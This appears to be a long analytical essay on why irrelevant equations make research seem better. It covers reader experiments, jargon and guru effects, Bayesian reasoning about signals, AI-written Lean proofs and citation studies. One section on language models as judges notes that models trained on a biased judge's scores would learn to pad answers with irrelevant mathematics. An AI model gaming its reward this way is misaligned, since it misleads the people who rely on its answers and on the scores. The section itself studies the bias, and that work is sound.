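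A study would need about 100 readers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 7.9 points between scientists and others. If the gap shrank by 58 per cent, as the typical effect did for Tyner and colleagues, the study would need nearly 600 in each. Claims about which readers are immune are therefore less well supported than the claim that the effect exists.

### Language models as readers

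Language models now do some of the reading that reviewers and examiners used to do. Developers use them as judges to rate answers, compare systems and provide the reward signal for training other models. If a judge gives extra marks for irrelevant mathematics or notation, the models trained on its scores will learn to add it.

Researchers have named several biases of this kind. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes "distraction", a tendency to give more attention to irrelevant or unimportant details. The paper also describes a way to test a judge, which is to take two answers of unequal quality, alter the worse one without improving it, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. The judge should prefer the better answer both times. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines "authority bias" as a possible tendency to give higher scores to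 answers with references to research, standards or experts, even if the references are irrelevant or made up. Among these examples, an irrelevant reference is probably the closest to an irrelevant equation.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested directly whether citations and scholarly wording change the scores language models give to answers. They took 4,500 questions from nine standard test sets and collected answers from a pool of capable models. They then changed the presentation of each answer but not its content, and had seven language models score the answers from 1 to 10. In some versions, a model inserted a plausible academic citation. In others, it added a few neutral, scholarly terms, and human raters confirmed that this kind of rewording did not affect quality. Other versions attributed the answer to a strong or a weak model, or added a note that 92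 per cent of reviewers had found it helpful.

The judges' scores did shift, but the results do not show that judges generally favour decorated answers. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered scores sharply, while favourable ones moved scores within a narrower range. Many alterations did not change the score. Marking down an answer because of its bad reputation is a different bias from the one Eriksson reported.

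Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of the shifts inside three of the models. They recorded the numbers each model computes while scoring a plain answer and its altered version, and estimated the typical difference. Adding this difference to those numbers while the model judged a plain answer moved the score as if the answer had been altered, and subtracting it while the model judged an altered answer moved the score back towards the original. Random changes of the same size had only about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the shifts are systematic rather than noise, but not much evidence of how common they are, because the researchers estimated the difference from cases in which the score had moved by at least two points.

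None of the seven kinds of alteration involved an equation. No known experiment has given a model judge irrelevant equations, though the literature is growing so fast that one could easily exist. Xu and colleagues' judges included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have overtaken all three, so even the citation results may not apply to the judges that developers were using at the end of 2026.

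Eriksson's design would be easy to adapt for a language model. Researchers could take several hundred abstracts, add an irrelevant equation to some and an equally long sentence without one to others, and leave the rest unchanged. Running one model a thousand times on the same two abstracts would measure one reader's response very precisely, but it would not be equivalent to recruiting a thousand readers. Researchers would also need new equations, because a model may well have seen Eriksson's paper in training and recognise its well-known nonsense equation.

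## Why would an equation that readers cannot follow raise their rating?

An equation that readers cannot follow makes a text harder to read, and research on processing fluency mostly finds that people rate harder texts lower. This is somewhat reasonable, because a coherent passage is easier to read than one that contradicts itself. On this evidence alone, we would expect Eriksson's equation to lower ratings from readers who could not understand it.

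### Harder texts usually do worse

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that 86 per cent of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments on Stanford students to test whether this works.

In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, 71 students each read an extract from an application for graduate study in English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. He multiplied each decision (+1 to admit, −1 to reject) by the reader's confidence to get a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered extracts −0.17 and the fully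 altered ones −2.1.

Mechanically substituting words can make prose clumsy, which might explain the low scores, so Oppenheimer also tested replacing long words with shorter ones. Another 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation abstract, either as written or simplified in this way. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.26 out of 7 for the original and 4.80 for the simplified version. Changing only the typeface had a similar effect. Readers rated an applicant's intelligence at 4.50 when the application was in Times New Roman and 4.04 when the same text was in a hard-to-read italic.

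The evidence for these differences is weaker than the paper suggests. The usual two-sided p-values, recalculated from its test statistics, are about 0.09 for the applications, 0.05 for the dissertation and 0.10 for the typefaces. The results all point in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) used texts closer to a research abstract. Its 43 German undergraduates, all of whom firmly believed that humans are causing climate change, each read four short texts. Two supported that belief, and two attributed climate change to natural causes. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other used everyday words. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the authors' credibility at 4.33 for the easy texts and 3.49 for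 the difficult ones.

Most of that gap came from the texts they already agreed with, which were rated 5.40 and 3.95. The other texts were rated 3.26 and 3.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of Eriksson's readers probably had no view on food sharing in the Torres Strait, and Scharrer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people agreed more with easy texts even when the claims were invented and they could have had no view on them. About a third of the students who read a difficult text mentioned its difficulty when they explained their verdict, so at least some of them knew they were objecting to it.

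The conflict with Eriksson's result is smaller than it first appears, because Oppenheimer and Scharrer's group made the whole text harder to read, while Eriksson added only one sentence containing an equation. Anyone who skipped that sentence still knew what the researchers had found. That could explain why the equation did little harm, but not why it raised ratings.

### Readers who thought better of difficult texts

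Some evidence suggests that people can be impressed by material they can't follow. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) begins with a hoax that other researchers published in 1973. They gave an actor the name Dr. Fox and an impressive invented biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. The lecture was a mixture of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The audiences found it clear and stimulating, and nobody realised that it was nonsense. They seem not to have noticed that they hadn't understood it, and since they thought it was clear, they can't have been admiring its difficulty.

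Armstrong looked for the same pattern in ten management journals. The 20 academics he surveyed tended to rate the journals with harder prose as more prestigious, with a correlation of about 0.67. *Administrative Science Quarterly* had the hardest prose and the highest rating, and *Supervisory Management* had the easiest prose and the lowest rating. But the prestigious journals may have harder prose because they publish work on harder subjects.

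To vary readability without changing content, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four published papers. He made an easier version of each and a harder version of two. The 32 management academics who replied, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it.

| Subject of the paper | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
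|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments in mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The academics rated the easier versions significantly lower than the rest, which Armstrong called "modest" support for the idea that unintelligible writing impresses. Support for the idea that harder writing is rated higher is weaker, because both of the harder versions scored below the originals. The academics may just have preferred the original prose to altered prose. The easier versions were also much simpler than anything in the easiest of the ten journals, so they may have looked odd as academic writing. The biggest gap by far was for the paper on queues, the most mathematical of the four, but each figure for that paper comes from only about 16 readers.

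How readers respond to a difficult text may depend on what they expect from it. Galak and Nelson (2011), in *The virtues of opaque prose*, ran three studies in which they made a text feel easier or harder through its font or the reader's facial expression. Readers thought better of a hard text when they believed its source aimed to inform than when they believed it aimed to entertain. A research abstract is meant to inform, so its readers may forgive or even welcome some difficulty. But Oppenheimer's dissertation abstract was also meant to inform, and readers responded better to the simpler wording. The two results are hard to reconcile unless it matters that Oppenheimer asked about the author's intelligence rather than the quality of the text.

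### Equations as a sign of scientific work

Eriksson acknowledges that the 2012 experiment did not test why the equation raised ratings. He suggests that people outside mathematics may hold it in undeserved awe, or that people may tend to be impressed by whatever they don't understand.

Awe of mathematics could come from experience. Someone who has seen equations mainly in physics textbooks and selective journals may come to treat them as a sign of careful work. Such a reader could be impressed just by noticing an equation, without trying to read it. They would then not experience the difficulty of following it, so their higher rating would not conflict with the fluency research, which finds that people tend to judge text less favorably when it is hard to process.

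If this explanation is right, a short equation should raise ratings about as much as a long one, and a nonsensical sentence in ordinary words should hardly raise them at all. People who have read more research have also had more chances to learn to treat equations as a sign of quality, which fits Eriksson's remark that the effect was at least as strong among the heaviest readers of research. Tal and Wansink explained their results with charts in much the same way, but those results failed to replicate, which is a reason to doubt that people respond like this to everything that looks scientific.

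### Difficulty as a sign of competence or effort

Readers might instead try the equation, find it too hard and credit the author for its difficulty. Oppenheimer lists some reasons why they might, though in his experiments they mostly did not. Readers expect writers to be as plain as they can, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice put as "avoid obscurity of expression". If a passage is still hard, readers may conclude that its ideas are hard too, and that the author must be clever to handle them. People who have struggled through a text may also want to believe that it was worth the effort, which is how Armstrong explained Dr. Fox's success.

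On this view symbols have no special effect, so a dense enough sentence in words should raise ratings as much as an equation does, and a harder equation should raise them more than an easy one. Armstrong's harder versions go against the second prediction, but there were only two of them. The wish to justify effort explains the 2012 result especially poorly, since participants could skip the equation and would then have had no effort to justify.

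### The guru effect

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) tries to explain why readers often judge writing they don't understand to be profound. He starts from how people interpret each other. If a guide showing visitors round a cathedral remarks that the river used to be higher, the visitors assume that the guide has a reason to mention it and look for a connection with the building. If they can't find one but trust the guide, they may well conclude that there is one and they have missed it.

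By this explanation, readers in the 2012 experiment assume that a model of "sequential effects" wouldn't be in an abstract about food sharing unless it were relevant. When they can't see how it is relevant, they blame their own grasp of mathematics and credit the researchers with a meaning that isn't there.

Trust in the author matters a great deal in this account. Readers may find a passage by an unknown student muddled when they would find the same passage deep if a celebrated thinker had written it. Sperber argues that admiration can also escalate as it spreads through a population. Readers who haven't understood a guru praise the work anyway, and their praise gives later readers more reason to assume that it has hidden depths.

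The best evidence for this kind of explanation comes from research on jargon. In *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, Cruz and Lombrozo noted that jargon had made explanations seem better in some studies and worse in others. They then reported nine experiments on 6,698 people in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025). Jargon made explanations harder to understand but could still make them more satisfying, because readers assumed that it filled gaps in otherwise incomplete explanations.

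For example, someone who reads that a bridge hums "because of the wind" may wonder how wind makes a bridge hum. If the text reads "because of aeroelastic coupling in the wind", a reader who has never heard of aeroelastic coupling may assume it is the missing step. The jobs abstract doesn't explain how the researcher analysed the applications, so its readers could have taken the equation to be that missing step.

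If that is what happened, an irrelevant equation should help a text with an obvious gap more than it helps a complete text. We can't tell from Eriksson's published figures whether it did. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people were less generous to poor explanations with jargon when they had first tried to produce an explanation of their own. Asking readers to write down how the equation bears on food sharing might have a similar effect, since most would soon find that they couldn't.

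To assume that jargon fills a gap, a reader only has to suppose that the author is competent, which requires much less than devotion to a guru. This explanation therefore fits the 2012 experiment better. The questionnaire presented the texts as the kind of abstract that researchers submit to conferences, and the paper mentions no famous name or other credentials.

### A liking for fundamental explanations

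People may also prefer explanations that seem to refer to a more basic level. The best-known evidence is a 2008 study in which Deena Weisberg and others added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) explains that the added words only restated something in terms of the brain. For instance, they said that the fusiform face area responds to faces, where the original described how people process faces. People without advanced training found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience added, especially when the explanations were bad. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

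*Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that in one of these studies, a plain mention of the brain was enough to raise ratings, even without jargon. Readers could have understood such a mention, so difficulty can't be the only thing that makes an irrelevant addition attractive.

A later experiment by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a similar preference across six sciences. For example, people preferred explanations in biology that included irrelevant chemistry. An irrelevant equation could raise ratings in the same way if readers think of mathematics as lying beneath all the sciences. But when Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which methods would help to investigate various phenomena, they mostly chose methods from the same field or the one immediately below it. For a study of food sharing, the field immediately below would be psychology, and Eriksson's added sentence contained no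 sign that its equation came from psychology.

### Where the explanations disagree

More than one of these explanations could be true, even of the same reader, but they make some different predictions about how much an irrelevant addition would raise ratings.

| Explanation | Nonsense sentence without mathematics | Reader told that the equation is irrelevant | Reader with mathematical training | Author of unknown standing |
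|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations as a learned sign | Little or no rise | Smaller rise, unless the response is automatic | Smaller rise, if training teaches which equations to distrust | Full rise |
| Difficulty as competence or effort | Rise, if it is hard enough | No rise, or a fall | Smaller rise, because the equation is less daunting | Full rise |
| Guru effect | Rise, if it could pass for meaningful | No rise | Smaller rise, because the reader can tell that nothing is missing | Smaller rise than for an eminent author |
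| Liking for fundamental explanations | Rise only if it seems to come from a more basic science | Smaller rise | Smaller rise | Full rise |

Of these four conditions, the 2012 experiment addressed only mathematical training, and only indirectly, by recording readers' degrees. The gap Eriksson found between fields does not favour any of the explanations, because they all predict a smaller effect among trained readers. Nor does the 2008 study's finding that neuroscience experts judged explanations no more satisfying, and sometimes less, when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

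Comparing an irrelevant equation with a nonsense sentence that contains no mathematics would better distinguish the four explanations. No known experiment has done this, but Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that technical words can be enough to raise ratings. If so, the explanation that relies on equations alone is at best incomplete, although symbols might still add something that words don't. Of the four, the milder form of the guru effect, in which readers merely presume that the author is competent, has the most evidence.

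No known experiment has measured how readers rate an abstract after being told that its equation is irrelevant. Readers who learn that an author padded an abstract have a good reason to mark it down, whichever explanation is true, so the experimenter should blame somebody else, such as a typesetter who pasted in a line from another paper. The nearest precedent is another of Oppenheimer's experiments, in which 27 students read an application either in clean print or in faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author's intelligence higher, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer thinks they could see that the printer was to blame and overcorrected for it. If readers normally take a hard equation as a sign of competence, overcorrection would give the abstract a lower rating than it would have had without the equation.

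Studies have tested the effect of an author's standing somewhat more directly, though none used an equation. Across three studies, *The Message or the Messenger* (2025) found that an expert witness's education and experience made little difference to how satisfying mock jurors considered the witness's explanation. This is some evidence against the guru effect, but that effect concerns passages readers can't understand, and witnesses try to make themselves understood.

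Oppenheimer came closer to testing the guru effect by giving 39 students the opening of Descartes' fourth *Meditation* in either a plainer or a harder published translation. Half the students knew that Descartes had written it, and half thought the author was anonymous. If the guru effect were at work, a famous name would keep the harder translation from lowering students' opinion of the author, or even make it raise their opinion. Students rated the author less intelligent when they read the harder translation, whether they knew it was Descartes (5.6, against 6.5 for the plainer one) or not (4.0 against 4.7). With only about ten students reading each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate guru effect. Both translations also made sense, unlike the equation in the 2012 experiment.

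## When is it reasonable to trust mathematics one cannot check?

It can be reasonable to give a paper extra credit for an equation one can't follow. If good papers contain equations more often than poor ones, an equation is some evidence of quality. The participants in the 2012 experiment may have been applying a rule that works well for real papers, and Eriksson gave them an abstract designed to make it fail.

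### An equation as evidence

Suppose that half of all papers are good, and that 40 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones contain an equation. Out of 100 papers, 20 good ones and 10 poor ones then have equations. A reader who sees an equation should therefore raise the chance that the paper is good from 50 per cent to 20 in 30, or about 67 per cent. If there is no equation, the reader should lower it to 30 in 70, or about 43 per cent.

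This calculation follows Bayes' rule. A reader who sees an equation multiplies the prior odds that the paper is good by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common equations are in good papers than in poor ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 40/20 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 1. If only 4 per cent of good papers and 2 per cent of poor ones had equations, the ratio would still be 2, so seeing an equation would be just as informative.

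An equation makes less difference to someone who already has a firm opinion. A reader who gives a paper a 90 per cent chance of being good, perhaps because of the journal it is in, starts from odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent, a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 17. The ratio should also be measured among papers that otherwise look alike. If careful researchers tend both to use equations and to describe their methods clearly, a reader who has already seen a clear description learns less from the equation.

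Eriksson's experiment did not measure this ratio, so it cannot show whether the participants were too generous to equations in general. They were wrong to rate the abstract higher for its equation, which was irrelevant. But adding about five points for an equation could still be right on average for the papers they normally read.

### When poor papers copy the sign

Now suppose people who write poor papers notice that readers reward equations, so they start adding them. The share of good papers with an equation stays at 40 per cent.

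| Poor papers with an equation | Chance that a paper with an equation is good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |

Once 40 per cent of poor papers have equations, the same share as good papers, an equation is no longer evidence of quality. Readers who still give credit for one are now making a mistake, although they are judging papers as they did before. If the share of poor papers with equations rises further, readers should count an equation against a paper.

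Mathematics that readers cannot check is therefore a reliable sign of quality only if something stops people who write poor papers from copying it. The effort required can stop them, because researchers who have built a model can print its equation in one line, while those who have not might need months to build one. But pasting in a meaningless equation takes a minute, so only the risk of punishment deters it. Suppose an equation raises a paper's chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, and an author whom a referee exposes loses goodwill worth three accepted papers. Faking an equation then benefits an author on average as long as referees expose fewer than one fake in thirty.

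Lay readers can't expose fake mathematics, so they depend on specialists who still check it. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Romer feared that economists were giving up on checking. He drew on the economics of used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Romer argued that readers who have wasted too much time on empty formalism will similarly stop taking any paper with symbols seriously, and authors will then stop doing the hard work that real theory takes. This outcome is worse than the one in the table, because the share of good papers with equations falls too. Romer recalled a time when economists who resorted to mathiness damaged their reputations, but suspected that this no longer happened in growth theory. However, Romer was a party to the dispute, and most of the essay's examples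 come from opponents.

Something similar seems to have happened to complex prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a statistical detector to flag preprints in three large archives that were probably written with a language model's help. Among unflagged preprints, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among flagged preprints they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

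Publication is an imperfect measure of quality here because complex prose may impress referees. But if that were the whole explanation, complex prose should have helped the model-assisted papers too. The detector also makes mistakes, and researchers who relied on a model may have differed from the rest in other ways. These problems make it hard to say what caused the reversal, but they matter less to a reader who only wants to know whether complex prose is still a sign of quality.

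Readers can look for signs that are harder to fake. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online job market that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Before the tool was introduced, workers who tailored their letters to the job were more likely to get callbacks. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and employers paid more attention to work histories.

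### Could readers have seen through the equation?

In the Bayesian defence, the only evidence is whether a paper contains an equation, but Eriksson's participants could also see, without doing any algebra, that the equation's symbols matched nothing in the abstract. Suppose that 40 per cent of good papers and 20 per cent of poor ones contain equations, and that among these the symbols match nothing in the abstract in 5 per cent of the good papers and 20 per cent of the poor ones. Such mismatches then occur in 2 per cent of all good papers and 4 per cent of all poor ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so finding a mismatch lowers the probability that the paper is good from 1/2 to 1/3. On these figures, a reader who notices the mismatch should think less of the paper, even though a reader who notices only that it contains an equation should think more of it.

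Some good questions about mathematics take little training to ask. Romer objected to a model in which "location" is an input to production, because it has no unit and refers to nothing that anyone could observe. One assumption of the model is that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Anyone who had read that assumption in plain words could have asked, as Romer did, whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old.

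Lay readers are in a weaker position than Romer, though, because they can't easily tell a meaningless symbol from an unfamiliar convention. Physicists write *c* for the speed of light without explaining it, and an outsider who took every unexplained letter for a bluff would dismiss a lot of sound physics. An abstract may also leave out definitions that are in the paper. It therefore seems fair to ask lay readers to notice when they can't connect an equation to the text, and to give it no credit until someone explains the connection. Asking them to mark the paper down is harder to justify, unless they know the field well enough to be confident that the connection is missing.

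People can't be expected to trust only the mathematics they have checked, since even specialists don't do that. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admits to giving up on fully understanding the original proofs of some famous theorems in the field. "Sometimes you have to trust the authors", Fortnow writes, along with others who have hopefully read the paper. Fortnow's trust rests on having heard some of the authors explain their work and knowing that rivals would have enjoyed finding a mistake, rather than on how difficult the mathematics looks.

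### Correct proofs at low cost

AI systems have changed what it takes to produce mathematics and how it can be checked. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. By the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

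Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that this certifies them well beyond what mathematicians would normally demand of a journal article. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes such results but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Lay readers must rely on some authority either way, however, and the software gives them better grounds for believing the theorem than a referee's approval would, because it is more reliable at checking whether each step follows.

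Sometimes there is no alternative to trust. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody is going to check that line by line, so even mathematicians must trust it as lay readers would.

But proofs that are easy to produce also weaken a sign of quality that lay readers used to rely on. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, and Friedman reports that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. An author with a weak argument no longer needs to risk a nonsense equation and can instead ask a model for a correct theorem on roughly the right subject. Once weak papers are as likely as strong ones to contain a correct theorem, its presence is no evidence of quality, as in the third row of the table above.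 A reader then has to find out what the theorem contributes to the argument.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean checks that a theorem, as written in the file, follows from its definitions and a few basic axioms. Someone still has to check that the file matches the claim in words. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, in notes on another of its proofs, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".

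Mistakes in translation can be small and hard to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about when a function reaches a highest value. Applied to heights on an island, the theorem is like the claim that one spot is at least as high as every other. A careless translation can turn this into the claim that for every spot there is one at least as high, which is trivially true because each spot is as high as itself. Lean would still accept a proof of it. In a pilot study, 19 per cent of one AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

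A Lean file may also cover only part of a paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results with Lean code where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

These gaps can be closed. When Anthropic had its models write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, which human experts maintain. Some gaps don't affect the conclusion. OpenAI's Lean proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false gives a slightly slower algorithm than its paper does, but the slower one is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

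Even a theorem that Lean has checked and experts have read may not prove a claim that sounds very similar. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that the theorem does not imply the conjecture, because it concerns computations that only add and multiply, and these could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The theorem raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent. His odds therefore rose from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Those are offhand round numbers, but the theorem evidently moved Aaronson less than a mere equation moved the reader in the invented example, where the ratio was 2.

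The gap between what is proved and what is concluded is wider when the conclusion is about the world. The consultant's theorem about home working would be easy to prove in Lean, but the proof would not be evidence about whether people keep up their pace at home. Lean could also certify the pendulum formula.

People may not have enough time to judge what theorems are good for. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a flood of machine-written proofs will exhaust their attention. This is a weak objection to the truth of the theorems, since Lean can check proofs without mathematicians' attention. It is a stronger concern for lay readers, who need specialists to explain what a theorem contributes to an argument.

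### What a lay reader can still ask

Most arguments about the world have several premises, and a theorem usually supports only one of them, so a lay reader can begin by asking which one. If the author can't say, the reader can apply the deletion test and see whether the argument is weaker without the theorem. In the consultant's report, the theorem supports only the premise that longer hours at an unchanged pace mean more output, which hardly anyone would doubt.

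The reader should also ask what the theorem assumes, in ordinary words, because many assumptions are easier to judge than the proof. A manager who can't follow the algebra may still know whether staff work more slowly at home. A language model can help by listing the assumptions in plain language, but the reader should not ask it to judge the argument, since presentation can sway a model's judgment too.

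It also helps to know whether specialists who reject the conclusion accept the step from the theorem to the conclusion. Their agreement is stronger evidence than that of the author's allies, because they have a motive to find fault. If, for example, allies would accept a sound step 95 per cent of the time and a faulty one 60 per cent of the time, an ally's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If opponents would accept a sound step 70 per cent of the time and a faulty one 10 per cent of the time, an opponent's acceptance has a ratio of 7. When opponents accept the step but deny an assumption, the disagreement is about that assumption, which the reader may be able to judge.

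People who believe the conclusion but reject the step are informative for the same reason. Aaronson is nearly certain that P ≠ NP and would have every reason to welcome a proof, but he does not treat VP ≠ VNP as one.

A lack of published objections is evidence for an argument only if its opponents have read the theorem. Specialists who think the conclusion absurd may never look at the mathematics behind it. The reader should look for a critic who states the theorem correctly and then says where the argument goes wrong. If there is no such critic, the reader can still trust a Lean certificate that the theorem is true, but has only the author's word that the theorem supports the conclusion.

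## Do equations win readers over outside experiments?

In ecology and evolutionary biology, papers full of equations get fewer citations, whereas we might expect them to get more if equations generally impressed readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals published in 1998, and looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper by May 2011. Papers with more equations per page had fewer citations.

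### Citations in biology

The average paper had 45 citations and 0.43 equations per page, counting only equations on their own line. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 43). At that rate, a paper that would have 45 citations with no equations would have about 32 with one per page and 23 with two. For citations from non-theoretical papers, the drop was 35 per cent. Citations from theoretical papers did not clearly fall, and long papers with many equations tended to get more citations from theoretical papers.

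The 28 per cent figure may overstate the loss for a typical paper. In the published estimates, the penalty shrinks as papers get longer, with each page multiplying the ratio of citations by about 1.02, though this trend could be due to chance. Unless Fawcett and Higginson rescaled the page counts first, 28 per cent is the estimate for a paper of zero pages, and a ten-page paper would lose only about 12 per cent per equation.

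Equations in an appendix made no detectable difference to citations, so Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some equations there. But the interval for appendices ran from 35 per cent fewer citations to 52 per cent more, so the penalty could be as large as the one for equations in the main text.

The journal, *PNAS*, printed several critical letters. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, repeated the analysis but allowed the effect of equations to differ between journals, which fitted the data better. In this model, an additional equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory. Gibbons also suggested that biologists may be less interested in theory than in observations, which could be sensible if most proposed theories are wrong. Papers with many equations usually contain a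 lot of theory, so citation counts alone can't show whether readers are avoiding the equations or the theory.

Other critics doubted that citations measure communication. In *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists* (2012), Fernandes pointed out that 32,000 papers had cited the description of BLAST, a tool for searching databases of genetic sequences, although researchers routinely misread the statistic it reports. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed readers for not knowing enough mathematics. They had once described a model of malaria immunity entirely in analogies, but could not use it for further work because they could not turn it into a formal model. They also feared that reviewers would check equations less carefully in an appendix. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes,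 Gibbons, and Kane*, answered that communicating theory requires adding explanation rather than removing equations.

None of this contradicts the 2012 experiment, because a field ecologist might admire a mathematical paper but never cite it if it doesn't help with their fieldwork. But if equations do raise a paper's standing among biologists, that hasn't been enough to make them cite it more.

### The dispute over physics papers

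Physicists have more mathematical training than most biologists, so equations should put them off less easily. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, took the first 1,000 articles from each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, grouped them by number of equations and plotted each group's average citations. When they used the biologists' groupings, citations fell slightly as equations increased. The decline seemed to vanish with narrower groups, and they concluded that equations had no significant effect.

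*Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* based its judgments of significance on error bars that showed the standard deviation of individual papers' citations, but the uncertainty of an average is much smaller. If the citation counts of 100 papers have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard error of 4. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, analysed the same data without grouping the papers and found 6 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page.

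Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, argued that the data were too noisy to identify a clear trend. Noise doesn't rule out a small average difference, even though it makes it hopeless to predict one paper's citations from its equations, so Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger statistical argument. Their causal argument is weaker. They calculated that 45 moderately cited papers with many equations would have gained 476 citations in total if the authors had halved the density of equations, which assumes that the equations themselves caused the papers to be cited less.

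The physics blog Backreaction (2016) offered a simpler explanation. An author who writes few words per equation assumes that readers already know the formalism, so the paper has a smaller audience. Physicists who skip it may just be deciding which calculations are worth their time.

### Reviewers and prize committees

Reviewers are more like Eriksson's participants than like people choosing what to cite, because they have to judge whatever the organisers send them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of equations in 8,586 submissions with reviewers' scores for contribution and found a correlation of 0.054. In 6,387 submissions from earlier years, the number of equations had no clear relation to scores for either technical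 or empirical novelty.

Jung and colleagues take the first result to suggest that formal mathematics can signal a contribution. With so many papers, though, even a negligible correlation is statistically significant, and this one explains about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the rankings. They also stopped counting at ten equations per paper, so they could not distinguish a paper with a dozen from one with a hundred.

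*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) examined how mathematical notation relates to a paper's acceptance, adjusting for length, topic and many other features. It used 24,888 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, and a second collection of 83,656 machine learning preprints aimed at various conferences.

| Feature, when one standard deviation above average | Chance of acceptance, ICLR | Chance of acceptance, preprints |
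|---|---|---|
| Mathematical notation per 1,000 words | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| References to numbered equations per page | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Length of the paper | 61.5% | 61.8% |

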